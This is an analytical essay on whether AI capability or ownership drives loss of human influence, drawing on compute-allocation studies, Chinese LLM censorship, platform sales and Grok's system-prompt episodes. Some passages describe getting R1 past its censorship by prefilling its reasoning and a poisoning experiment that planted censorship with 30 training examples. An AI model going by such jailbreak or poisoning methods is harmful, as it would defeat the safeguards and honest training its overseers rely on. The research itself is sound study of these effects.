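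Comparing well-supplied projects with poorly supplied ones is usually misleading, because funders give more to projects they expect to succeed. XSEDE separated the judgment of a project's needs from the decision about how much it got. Every quarter, a committee of about 60 researchers recommended an amount of computing for each project. Reviewers did not learn how much capacity was available, or how much everyone had requested, until they had finished their individual reviews. Demand consistently exceeded supply, so staff then cut the recommended amounts with a formula:

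award = (1 − *G*) × (*R*ₙ + *F* × *R*ₒ) × size adjustment

Here *R*ₙ is the part of the recommendation that NSF grants supported, and *R*ₒ is the rest, which the factor *F* reduces. The size adjustment protects small projects. *G* is the general cut that makes all the awards fit the available capacity.

Suppose the committee recommends 100 units for a project with half its funding from the NSF, *F* is 0.8 and the size adjustment makes no difference. In a quiet quarter, with *G* at 0.1, the project gets 0.9 × (50 + 40) = 81 units. In a busy quarter, with *G* at 0.3, the same project gets 63. The 18-unit difference depends only on how much other people asked for.

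The cut is therefore close to random among projects with the same recommendation and the same share of NSF funding. After Boudou and McKeon adjusted for both, as well as for each project's field and starting year, the size of the cut was unrelated to the lead researcher's seniority, type of university, or earlier publications and citations. Researchers who seemed to have inflated their requests did not get noticeably different cuts either.

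Renewals could bias the study's estimate. Researchers could apply for more time in later quarters, and the committee checked that their earlier awards had produced something. Boudou and McKeon add up all of a project's awards and recommendations, then hold the total recommendation constant. But a generous early award could lead to papers, then to a renewal, and so to a larger total recommendation. Holding that total constant would hide part of the early award's benefit. They also expect renewals to make their estimate too low because the formula cut larger recommendations more.

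### More papers on less popular topics

On average, projects received 90% of what the committee recommended. Boudou and McKeon report that an extra 10 percentage points led to about 15% more papers, but their regression implies a smaller effect. The outcome is the logarithm of the number of papers and the coefficient is 0.902, so 10 extra points should raise the number by *e*^0.0902 − 1, or about 9%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 15%.

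The reported 15% seems to be the 146% effect of going from no allocation to a full one, divided by ten. Percentage effects compound, so dividing by ten overstates the effect of a small change. When Boudou and McKeon used the amount of computing instead of the share, they found that 10% more computing led to about 6% more papers.

Recalculating their other results changes some of those too.

| Effect of 10 more percentage points | As reported | Implied by the coefficients |
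|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | +15% | +9% |
| How much other researchers study the project's topics | −5% | −7% |
| Number of topics in an average paper | +5% | +4% |
| Topics in the paper with the newest topics | 4 years newer | 5 months newer |

The findings still point in the same direction. Researchers with more computing power wrote more papers, on less popular topics and with a broader scope. Their most exploratory papers also moved further from their own earlier work. Journal quality did not change, and average citations did not clearly change. Each project's least-cited paper received fewer citations, although this result is statistically weak.

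A 2026 dissertation, *Technology commercialization, competition, and the direction of innovation*, includes a later version of the study. It reports the same pattern but gives more emphasis to the loss of citations, which it describes as a possible drawback of more novel work. The numbers may change again, since Boudou (2026) lists the paper as under revision for the journal *Organization Science*.

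XSEDE projects all used the same public programme, so differences in ownership cannot explain why some produced more. The study therefore gives a rare clean estimate of the effect of compute alone. But it provides little direct evidence about AI, since the most common fields were materials research and biophysics. It also measures published papers, which are very different from ordinary people's influence. The most relevant finding, on research topics, suggests that a shortage of compute narrows the range of questions that independent researchers choose to study.

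### GPUs and citations in language research

Evidence from AI research looks less favourable to public compute. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. They multiplied the number of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) each paper reported by the chips' peak speed. Only 38.5% of papers gave enough detail for this.

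Among papers on the same topic from the same year, having ten times the GPU capability was associated with a citation rank 3.5 percentile points higher. Adding GPU capability to the analysis explained only another 0.4% of the variation in rank. Each year, the top fifth of papers by GPU capability had at least 84% of the total capability but no more than 32% of the citations.

These results are compatible with the XSEDE study, which found more papers but no clear rise in average citations. A study of published papers cannot count those that researchers never wrote because they lacked GPUs. Chen and colleagues also compare papers on the same topic, so they leave out any advantage researchers get from using compute to work on different topics, which is one of the effects Boudou and McKeon found.

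A factor that explains little of the variation can also still have a sizable effect. In another of Chen and colleagues' models, ten times the GPU capability was associated with 61% more expected citations. Citations vary so much for other reasons that even an effect of this size explains little of the difference between papers.

These figures don't establish causation, since well-equipped teams may also have stronger researchers. In a smaller sample, accounting for authors' and institutions' track records reduced the difference in rank from 3.1 to 2.7 points. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports only a positive correlation between compute and citations across 6,517 papers.

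The GPUs that a paper reports are also becoming a poorer guide to how much it depends on compute. A researcher who queries a company's model over the internet may report no hardware, although the work relies on a lot of it. Counting such a paper as independent of the large owners would be a mistake in a study of concentration.

### How much compute governments provide

The main American programme for AI researchers is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimated that the pilot's first machines together had about as much computing power as 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Meta alone planned to have bought 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024.

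Most of the pilot's machines already had other scientific users, so AI projects could use them only part of the time. CSET estimated that AI projects were allocated about 3.2 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total, which the machines could complete in about ten days at full speed. It judged this enough to train a model like GPT-3.5 once, but not GPT-4. The programme divided this compute among many projects. One supercomputer, Summit, supplied 87.5% of the capacity and was due to close in October 2024. The other machines combined had only about as much capacity as 600 H100s.

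NAIRR has since grown. According to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, it has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, with help from 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors. Those counts are evidence that access has spread, but they don't measure how much compute each team received, which could be anything from a few hours on a small machine to a large share of a supercomputer.

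Switzerland has concentrated more of its public compute in one place. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes Alps, a national supercomputer with 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, each about as fast as an H100 for this purpose. Alps is roughly twice the size of the original NAIRR pilot, but has less than 2% of the compute that SpaceXAI, which had the least of the five large developers, was using at the end of 2025. Public machines of this size can carry out a single large training run, but they cannot match a frontier company's whole research programme.

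### Apertus and Kimi K2.5

In September 2025 two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus, a language model in two sizes that they had trained on the Alps supercomputer. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, they published the weights, the training data and the complete recipe. They trained the larger model, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens of text.

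Training a model takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. For the larger Apertus model:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Coles and colleagues report that the Apertus run took about three months and more than six million GPU hours. Each GPU must therefore have averaged about 290 trillion useful operations a second, or 30% of its peak speed, which is plausible for a run of this size. CSET calculated its NAIRR figure by assuming that the hardware always runs at peak speed. At 30% of peak, the pilot's whole allocation would have covered about 15% of the Apertus run.

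Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model Moonshot released in January 2026, was trained with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. So a public project and a private company used almost the same compute on their final training runs. If compute alone determined capability, the two models would perform about equally well.

Kimi K2.5 and Apertus do not appear to be equally capable. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) reports results among the best in the world in coding, vision and reasoning. Some users called Apertus "unusable" when it appeared, according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* The Apertus team also has different aims. Project co-leader Imanol Schlag said in a CSCS announcement (2026) that Apertus was "not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

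The size of the gap is harder to establish. Artificial Analysis gives the original Apertus no score on the current version of its index. CloudPrice's *Apertus 70B Instruct* lists an earlier score of 7.7 on an unnamed version of an "Intelligence Index". *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* gives 51 as the top score on version 4.0, for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The two scores may come from different versions, so they support the conclusion that Apertus was far behind the frontier, but they don't allow a precise comparison with Kimi K2.5.

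### What else explains the gap

The two developers used their compute differently. Apertus uses all its parameters for every token. Kimi K2.5 is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only the parts of the network most relevant to each token. According to the reference page *Kimi K2.5*, it uses 32.6 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters per token. By the same rule of six operations, Moonshot could train a model with 15 times as many parameters as Apertus on twice as much data.

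| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 17 trillion | 7.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | about 30 trillion (implied) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |

The training data also differed. The Apertus team used only publicly available text, removed personal information, and excluded websites that had opted out of AI crawling, even if they opted out after the text was collected. About 40% of the data was non-English, covering more than 1,000 languages. This makes the model more useful to speakers of Romansh, for example, but would add little to its scores on tests that are mostly in English.

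Later training stages probably also matter. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on text and images jointly through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. The first Apertus could not take images as input and had no option to reason through a problem before answering.

Version 1.5, released in July 2026, added both. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) says it also follows instructions better, works better with external tools and can handle four times as much text at once. Training the larger model on another 2 trillion tokens took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations, which added only 13% to the compute used in the original run. By September, Swissinfo reported that Apertus was closing the gap with its rivals but was still weak on key tasks. If the same tests showed a large improvement between the two versions, the extra compute probably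 wouldn't explain most of it.

Projects with equal final training runs can also have unequal research budgets. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Epoch AI reports that OpenAI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) spent most of their research compute on work other than final training runs, such as experiments. CSCS provided just over 10 million GPU hours for Apertus and several specialised models, and the main run used more than six million of them. The Swiss team therefore had much less room to experiment before committing to a design. Moonshot is not in Epoch AI's analysis, but if it divided its compute as those companies did, its total was far larger than the Swiss project's.

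Experience and staff are harder to measure. Coles and colleagues describe engineers adapting a machine built for many kinds of science while other researchers were still using it. Preparing the text slowed the shared storage system, and checking which websites had opted out produced so much traffic that internet providers mistook it for an attack. A company with its own AI data centres has usually solved such problems while building earlier models.

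Some of these differences follow from who owned the project. The Apertus team chose its data rules to build a model that a public institution could defend, and a private owner might have chosen different rules. If those rules lowered capability, ownership affected capability through something other than money. Attributing the whole gap to a lack of skill or compute would miss this effect.

Researchers could test the effect of the data rules directly, because Apertus comes with its data and training code. They could train small copies with and without the excluded websites and compare the results. The same experiment would not be possible with Moonshot's model, since the European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* found no training code in the company's public repository.

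Apertus may be capable enough for particular jobs, although it is not the missing example of highly capable AI outside private control. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents without a commercial provider, and the Basel news outlet Bajour runs it locally to search transcripts of the cantonal parliament. A researcher could compare Ticino with a canton that buys equally good translation from a company. If Ticino's staff had more say over how the system worked, or its government could resist price rises more easily, the difference would more likely be due to ownership than to capability.

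### Whether state ownership spreads control

A government that builds its own data centres reduces the private companies' share of compute but becomes a large owner itself. Suppose five companies each own a fifth of all AI compute, which gives a Herfindahl index of 2,000. If a government then builds enough capacity to hold a fifth of the new total, each company's share falls to 16% and the index falls to 1,680. If the government kept building until it held more than a third, the index would rise above 2,000 again. If it took over all five companies instead, the index would be 10,000.

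Counting the state as one owner is right if a minister can redirect every machine, but it overstates concentration if binding rules divide the compute among users. XSEDE's rules left little room for favouritism, because staff could cut one project's award more than another's only through the formula. Even so, the funder favoured its own projects. Boudou and McKeon's results imply that a project with only NSF funding received a share about 10 percentage points higher than a similar project with none.

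Governments can also decide what public compute is used for. The NSF says that NAIRR aligns with the White House's AI Action Plan, and a later administration could set other priorities. Deelman, Dongarra and colleagues (2025) observe in *High-performance computing at a crossroads* that national interests shape how governments around the world invest in supercomputers. Users of a public machine may therefore avoid a company's terms but still depend on political decisions.

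This makes some possible findings ambiguous. Suppose a government ran highly capable AI on its own chips and its citizens lost influence. On the design-driven account, this would be because the government needed their work less, much as Kulveit and colleagues argue about states that depend on oil revenue. On the ownership-driven account, it would be because control was still concentrated, in the state instead of a company. It would be more informative if citizens kept their influence even though the AI could do most of their jobs, because that would show that capability alone is not enough to take it away.

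A study of public compute should therefore record who allocates it, who can withdraw it and what users keep afterwards. If Switzerland closed Alps, it could not recall the copies of Apertus that users had already downloaded. Public ownership has less effect further up the supply chain, since Alps runs on Nvidia's chips.

A programme with both public and private resources could go further by running an experiment that randomly assigns some successful applicants time on a government machine and others the same amount of computing from a commercial cloud. Because the amount would be the same, any later difference in their choice of topics, their willingness to criticise AI companies or the prices they pay would come from who supplied the compute. To study human influence more widely, the applicants would have to include organisations such as local newspapers, trade unions and town councils as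 well as research teams.

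## Comparing one system under different owners

Publicly owned AI systems are still much weaker than the best private ones, so comparing the two cannot separate the effects of ownership from those of capability. Researchers can instead compare how a single system behaves under two owners. If its capability is the same in both cases, capability cannot explain a difference in behaviour. The comparison works only if the system stays the same, control actually changes hands, and nothing else that affects the outcome changes at the same time. Even then, it misses part of the effect of ownership, because owners also decide how to train a system.

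Research on censorship in Chinese AI models shows why it helps to hold the system fixed. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* put 145 political questions to models from inside and outside China. The Chinese models refused to answer far more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, which suggests that politics, not just weaker technology, caused it. But the models also differed in their training, so the comparison cannot show what each company added when it ran its own model.

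### The same open-weight model on different hosts

Many companies can host the same open-weight model and sell access to it. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 of the 29 hosts on one comparison service offered DeepSeek's V3 or R1 models in late 2025. Li, He and colleagues work for the company that runs that service.

Two hosts can sell different services under the same model name. Li and colleagues found differences in speed, input length limits and error reporting. Hosts can also *quantise* a model, or store its weights less precisely to save memory, which can change its answers. Of the seven hosts in *Silent Updates* (2026), only one disclosed its quantisation settings for each model.

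A researcher should therefore check that the host is running the published weights. One way is to run those weights privately, collect many answers to the same prompts from the private copy and from the host, and test whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain.

*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, tested several models on 160 pictures about subjects that Chinese authorities censor, such as the Tiananmen protests and the Falun Gong movement, asking for descriptions in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. To compare hosts, it tested Alibaba's Qwen3 VL on both Alibaba's own cloud and Novita, an American host.

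| Host | Language of the prompt | Share of sensitive images Qwen3 VL described |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | All three combined | Under 30% |
| Novita | English | 98% |
| Novita | Simplified Chinese | 80% |
| Novita | Traditional Chinese | 65% |

The form of the refusals helps show where they came from. Alibaba's service returned error messages about inappropriate content, which points to a filter outside the model. On Novita, the model almost always refused in ordinary sentences, so those refusals probably came from the weights. Alibaba's filter also blocked 15% of a set of harmless control images, mostly of protests in other countries, such as Black Lives Matter marches and the Indian farmers' demonstrations. Novita blocked none of the control images.

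Even when Qwen answered on an American host, its descriptions of Tiananmen images tended to avoid words such as "crackdown" and to stress order and unity. Counting only refusals would therefore overstate how much censorship the change of host removed. Ryan and colleagues also did not confirm that the two hosts ran identical weights.

### What DeepSeek's service adds to its models

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is a better-studied case. Fortune (2025) reported that users soon noticed DeepSeek's app would start typing an answer about Tiananmen Square, then delete it and suggest another subject. Something other than the model was deleting the answer the model had written.

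Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) measured this behaviour in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. They decrypted the traffic between their own browser and five Chinese chatbots, which let them read text that the server sent but the website then hid. They could therefore compare the same answer with and without the filter, holding the weights, prompt and time fixed.

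In March 2025, they asked each service 80 sensitive questions in three written languages, five times each. DeepSeek's filters blocked 230 of the 1,200 attempts, and blocked 88 of the 240 question-and-language combinations at least once. The website was running DeepSeek's V3 model, not R1. Most blocks came after the model had begun to answer, usually when it had written nearly the whole reply. Asking who leads China reliably set off the filter because the answer contains Xi Jinping's name.

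These filters were inconsistent. Across all five services, they removed at least one answer to 349 questions, but removed the answer on every attempt for only 29 of them. A researcher who asks each question once could easily mistake this randomness for a difference between hosts.

Chinese law requires AI services to restrict political content, so a filter may reflect the state's wishes more than the owner's. But the companies seem to have some discretion, since under the same law Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 of the 240 questions and ByteDance's blocked 14. The models also differed, which may explain some of the gap.

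### What training left in R1's weights

Running R1 privately removes DeepSeek's filters, but the model still censors its answers. In *R1dacted* (2025), Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues put 2,880 questions to R1 on 96 subjects that are sensitive in China. It censored every answer on 66 of the subjects and more than 90% of answers on 86. It usually skipped its normal reasoning and recited a short official statement, for instance that Taiwan has always belonged to China. It rarely refused outright.

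Subtracting a result like this from one for DeepSeek's own service can give a misleading estimate of the host's effect. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked R1 about 646 censored topics through DeepSeek's paid service for developers. R1 gave no answer on 12 topics, and its answers on another 72 contained none of the topic's key words. Together, these are 13% of the topics. Taken at face value, that figure would mean that DeepSeek's service censored far less than a private copy of the same model.

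The studies almost certainly disagree because they define censorship differently. An official statement about Taiwan mentions Taiwan, so Qiu and colleagues would not have counted it as censorship, but Naseh and colleagues would have. Measuring the host's effect requires the same prompts and the same definition in both places.

Early reports also mistook the small versions of R1 that run on a laptop for R1 itself. DeepSeek made these by distillation, training Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs. Naseh and colleagues tested the distilled models on 10,030 English prompts that R1 had censored, and the models censored almost none of them. Comparing DeepSeek's app with a laptop version therefore means comparing different models as well as different hosts.

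| Model | Who trained it last | Share of the 10,030 prompts censored |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | 100%, because the researchers chose prompts that R1 censored |
| V3 | DeepSeek | 13.4% |
| Six small models distilled from R1 | DeepSeek | 0.15–0.30% |
| R1 1776 | Perplexity | 0% |

### Retraining the model under a new owner

R1 1776 is a version of R1 that the American search company Perplexity published in early 2025. Perplexity's staff identified about 300 censored topics and trained the model further on 40,000 prompts about them. Because the new owner changed the weights on purpose, comparing R1 with R1 1776 captures part of an owner's influence on training, which a comparison using identical weights leaves out.

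Capability stayed roughly constant. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* compares the two models on four benchmarks of knowledge, reading and mathematics, and describes the retraining as widening R1's scope without degrading its overall performance. The fall from 100% to zero probably overstates the effect a little, because the set contained only prompts on which R1 had already failed.

The new answers were not always good. In one case R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen. Naseh and colleagues also got the original R1 to answer by writing the first few words of its reasoning for it, which worked on 98% of the prompts. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compare the two versions' answers for accuracy, it rated the original R1's higher 58% of the time and R1 1776's higher 42%. R1's training had evidently given it a good deal of information about these subjects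 and also taught it not to discuss them.

An experiment in the same paper shows how little data an owner would need to add such behavior. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples, then repeated the training with 30 censored answers about Taiwan mixed in. The second model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and the censorship spread to some other Chinese political topics. It scored 81% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 85% for the first model, and no lower on two other reasoning tests, so the two models would barely differ on a benchmark index.

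R1's censorship comes partly from the weights and partly from the service around them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reaches a similar view, rejecting the ideas that censorship is a superficial layer over a neutral model and that nobody can remove it. But dividing the total between the two sources raises the problem Lewontin described. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter would block 40 of 100 questions and the trained model would censor 80, including 30 of the same ones, so that together they stop 90.

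| Change | Questions still censored | Questions recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 0 |
| Remove the filter only | 80 | 10 |
| Retrain the model only | 40 | 50 |
| Do both | 0 | 90 |

The two separate gains add up to only 60 of the 90 questions, because the other 30 stay censored until somebody removes both obstacles. Moving R1 to a new host measures only the first gain, so it would greatly understate the original owner's importance.

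Outsiders can rarely do even this much with closed models, since they cannot run the weights without the developer's filters. When a second company sells the same model, comparing the two services is a partial substitute. *Silent Updates* notes that Microsoft's Azure service applies default content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service does not.

### The sale of TikTok's American business

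The sale of a whole platform involves far more people than a change of host. The recommendation algorithms that determine what users see on TikTok or X are also AI systems, though not frontier models.

On 22 January 2026 TikTok announced that a new joint venture with mostly American investors had taken over its US business. Users soon complained that the app was suppressing videos critical of President Trump and of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Many suspected the new owners, who included Larry Ellison's company Oracle. But on 25 January TikTok had a large outage, while a winter storm was cutting power in the region where Oracle has several data centres.

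A team linked to New York University separated the two explanations by adding topics that no owner would have a political reason to suppress. Guinaudeau, Rutherford and colleagues, writing in Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?*, counted public posts from 1 to 29 January that contained political words such as "ice", "trump" and "epstein", and others that contained "recipe" or "oscar". The logic is a *difference-in-differences*:

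effect on political posts = change in political posts − change in non-political posts

Posts on every topic dropped almost to zero on 25 January and recovered about a day later. Total views also fell together and then began to rise. An outage explains this pattern much better than censorship does. Censorship would be a plausible explanation if, for example, political posts had fallen by 90% and recipes by 10%.

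Guinaudeau and colleagues could not see private messages or what TikTok recommended to any particular person. They also did not separate posts for and against Trump, so the totals would look normal if TikTok had hidden some critical posts while promoting about as many friendly ones. Their data stop a week after the sale, when the new owners might not yet have changed much.

A later study, *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026), looked for a difference in reach between political sides. It recorded the hourly views of 2,753 videos from 67 accounts between 3 and 28 April 2026. Treating all 556,946 readings as separate evidence made one side appear to reach fewer people, with odds against chance of more than 10¹⁴⁰ to one. The gap disappeared when the study compared accounts instead.

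The first result was an illusion, because a video that is popular at noon is still popular at one o'clock and the second reading adds almost nothing. A standard formula gives the number of independent observations that *m* readings with correlation *ρ* are worth:

effective observations = *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

A typical video in the study had 99 readings. If the correlation between them were 0.95, they would provide only as much information as about 1.05 independent observations (99 / 94.1). The accounts on the side that seemed suppressed were also larger, and their posts on Israel and Palestine were mostly in Arabic.

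Ibrahim and Girmay could rule out moderate or large differences in the reach of videos about Trump and about Israel and Palestine, but not small ones, and they had too few videos about ICE to tell. They also began measuring ten weeks after the sale and had no comparable measurements from before it, so they could not say whether the new owners had changed anything.

The sale is a weak test of ownership because control only partly changed hands. Sifaoui (2026), in *The TikTok saga*, reports that ByteDance, the Chinese parent company, kept almost 20% of the venture, along with TikTok's shopping and advertising businesses. It also kept the intellectual property in the algorithm, which Oracle can inspect but cannot change on its own. The venture also plans to retrain the algorithm on American users' data, so the system will change too. If TikTok's recommendations shift in 2027, researchers will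 have to work out whether the new owners or the new training data caused it.

### Twitter after October 2022

Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022 was a much more complete change of control, because it turned a company with many shareholders into one that a single person could direct. But Musk also changed other things. He dismissed about half the staff within days, reinstated suspended accounts and dissolved the company's Trust and Safety Council. Some users left for rivals such as Mastodon.

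If owning Twitter allowed Musk to make these decisions, they are mediators, and their effects count as effects of the sale. Users leaving is harder to handle. If calmer users leave, the average post becomes angrier even if the remaining users don't change how they write.

In *X-pressing Intimacy*, Pal, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied how openly people discussed their mental health before and after the sale. They collected about 824,000 tweets in which people seemed to describe their own anxiety, depression, bipolar disorder, borderline personality disorder or suicidal thoughts, and used a language model to rate how much personal detail each tweet gave. After the sale, tweets about anxiety, depression and borderline personality disorder became less intimate, while more of the tweets about suicide were highly intimate.

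When the researchers compared these four changes with 266,000 general tweets, only the shift in tweets about borderline personality disorder remained statistically significant. Without that comparison, they might have attributed all four changes to the sale.

Even the remaining result is uncertain. The period before the sale lasts almost five years and includes the pandemic, while the period after it lasts about three months, all in autumn and winter. Users contributed fewer than two tweets each on average, so the study largely compares different people and cannot show whether individuals became more guarded or the more open ones left.

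The general tweets used for comparison also had the same new owner, a problem the TikTok study shares. If the sale made everyone on Twitter more guarded, subtracting the change in general tweets would remove that effect along with the background trends. Comparing topics within a platform can show whether a new owner treats some of them differently, but not whether the owner changed the whole platform. To measure that, researchers would need similar posts from a platform that was not sold and did not receive many of Twitter's departing users.

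### Grok's instructions

An owner can also change a system's behaviour without selling or retraining it. Chatbots receive a *system prompt*, written instructions that the company adds to every conversation. Editing the prompt changes what the model does within minutes. Musk's AI company xAI provided several examples in 2025 with its chatbot, Grok.

In February 2025, users found that Grok's prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. On 14 May, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies about unrelated matters. Musk had often raised the subject. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, and it began publishing Grok's prompts. In July,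 xAI apologised for antisemitic posts by Grok, which it blamed on an update, live for 16 hours, to code outside the language model.

These episodes come close to a controlled experiment, because xAI made a change and then reversed it. If the behaviour appears when an instruction is added and stops when it is removed, the instruction is the likely cause. The episodes are weaker evidence of what Musk wanted, because xAI attributed the first two to staff who acted without permission, and outsiders cannot check that claim. Either way, the episodes show how much one person with access to a prompt can do when a single company runs the service.

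Another episode that July is harder to classify. When people asked the new Grok 4 for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering. xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, so it looked for what xAI or Musk had said in order to match the company's position. The company then changed the prompt to discourage this.

According to xAI, nobody had asked Grok 4 to search for its owner's opinions, which makes the behaviour look like a feature of the system's design. But the views it spread depended entirely on who the owner was. If someone else had bought xAI, Grok 4 might have searched for the new owner's opinions in the same way. The searching would then count as design, and the views as an effect of ownership.

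### Anthropic's hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Owners can also change how much of a model's capability each customer receives. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one set of weights as two products: Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5, for everyone, with filters on dangerous subjects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5 until a filter detects such a subject, after which it performs about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model.

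For most of these subjects, users were notified when Fable 5 switched to the weaker model. But Anthropic said in the original system card (quoted in Willison, 2026) that it would limit Claude's effectiveness on requests about building frontier AI systems, such as those about the infrastructure for training large models. Users would still get an answer from Fable 5, without being told that it was worse than it could have been. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

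Anthropic said it imposed the limits for safety, because it did not want to speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, replied that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research, so the policy would widen its lead. Anthropic's reason and Howard's objection can both be true. The limits applied to a type of request rather than to specific rivals, so they would also have affected academics working on the same problems.

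After a day of criticism, Anthropic ended the secrecy but kept the restriction. Flagged requests now go openly to Opus 4.8. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Anthropic said it had chosen hidden limits because users can probe visible ones, so those take longer to make robust. It called the choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

An outside researcher who tested Fable 5 on AI development during those first days could have recorded a low score and concluded that the weights were less capable than they were. Studies that hold capability fixed usually rely on benchmark scores, which an owner can distort by secretly lowering performance on chosen subjects. The 0.03% figure is also a poor guide to the harm, because the affected requests would have come mostly from the few people who build or study large models.

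### From changed behaviour to lost influence

Together, the R1 and Grok cases are strong evidence that whoever controls a system can change its behaviour while its capability stays about the same. The ownership-driven account also requires that people lose influence as a result, which none of these studies measured. They counted blocked answers and views, and analysed the wording of tweets.

Changing a system's owner also doesn't necessarily change how concentrated ownership is. Moving Qwen from Alibaba to Novita replaces one company with another. Control is spread more widely when users can choose among more hosts. If DeepSeek's website blocks a question, the user can take it to another company that runs the same model, or use R1 1776, but a user whom Anthropic restricts cannot get Fable 5 elsewhere. The same filter might therefore reduce people's influence much less when the weights are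 open, provided that they notice the filter and know where else to go.

To test this, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to use R1 through a service with DeepSeek's filters, through one without them, or through whichever of the two they chose. After a few weeks, researchers could measure what the volunteers knew about a disputed event and whether they had acted on that knowledge by signing a petition or contacting a representative. If volunteers with a choice knew as much and acted as often as those without filters, competition among hosts would be protecting them. If most volunteers with a choice stayed with whichever service appeared first, having many hosts would make little difference.

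Anthropic's reversal is a small piece of evidence that outsiders can influence a leading company, since they made it change its policy in about a day. But those outsiders were well-known researchers, a former White House adviser and former employees, and they could object only because Anthropic had disclosed the limits in a 319-page document. A worker whose employer's AI system quietly favours the employer would have neither their prominence nor a disclosure to object to.

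These cases also do not count against the design-driven account, because changing the host or system prompt would not make institutions depend on people's work again. Testing that account requires changing the system while keeping the owner the same.

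## Comparing different systems under one owner

Researchers can test the design-driven account by keeping the *controller* (whoever decides what a system is for) the same and changing either the system or people's access to it. Suppose a company puts a much more capable model into its office assistant but keeps the price, contract and instructions the same. If its customers' employees then win smaller pay rises, a change of owner cannot explain it.

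The result would still depend on how concentrated ownership was at the time. If a few companies dominated the market, the measured effect of a change in capability would be an estimate of *a* + *c* in the notation of the four-cell example, which is the effect of capability alone plus any extra effect of combining it with concentrated ownership. Estimating *a* alone would require measuring the same change in a market with many independent owners.

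### Model size, later training and persuasion

The largest experiments of this kind measure how well AI changes political opinions. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Most talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group. The researchers wrote every model's instructions, so the same people set the goal of every system.

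To isolate the effect of size, the researchers took open-weight models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters and trained them all further on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations. To isolate the effect of further training, they trained two Llama models of fixed size for persuasion in two ways. One was *fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate examples. The examples were about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The other used a *reward model*, a separate AI system that predicts how much each possible reply will change someone's mind. The Llama model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the reward model picked one.

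| Change | Effect on agreement, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute, all models | +1.6 |
| Ten times the training compute, open models with identical later training | +1.8 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) |
| Choosing replies with a reward model | +2.3 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | +3.5 |
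| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the user | +0.4 |

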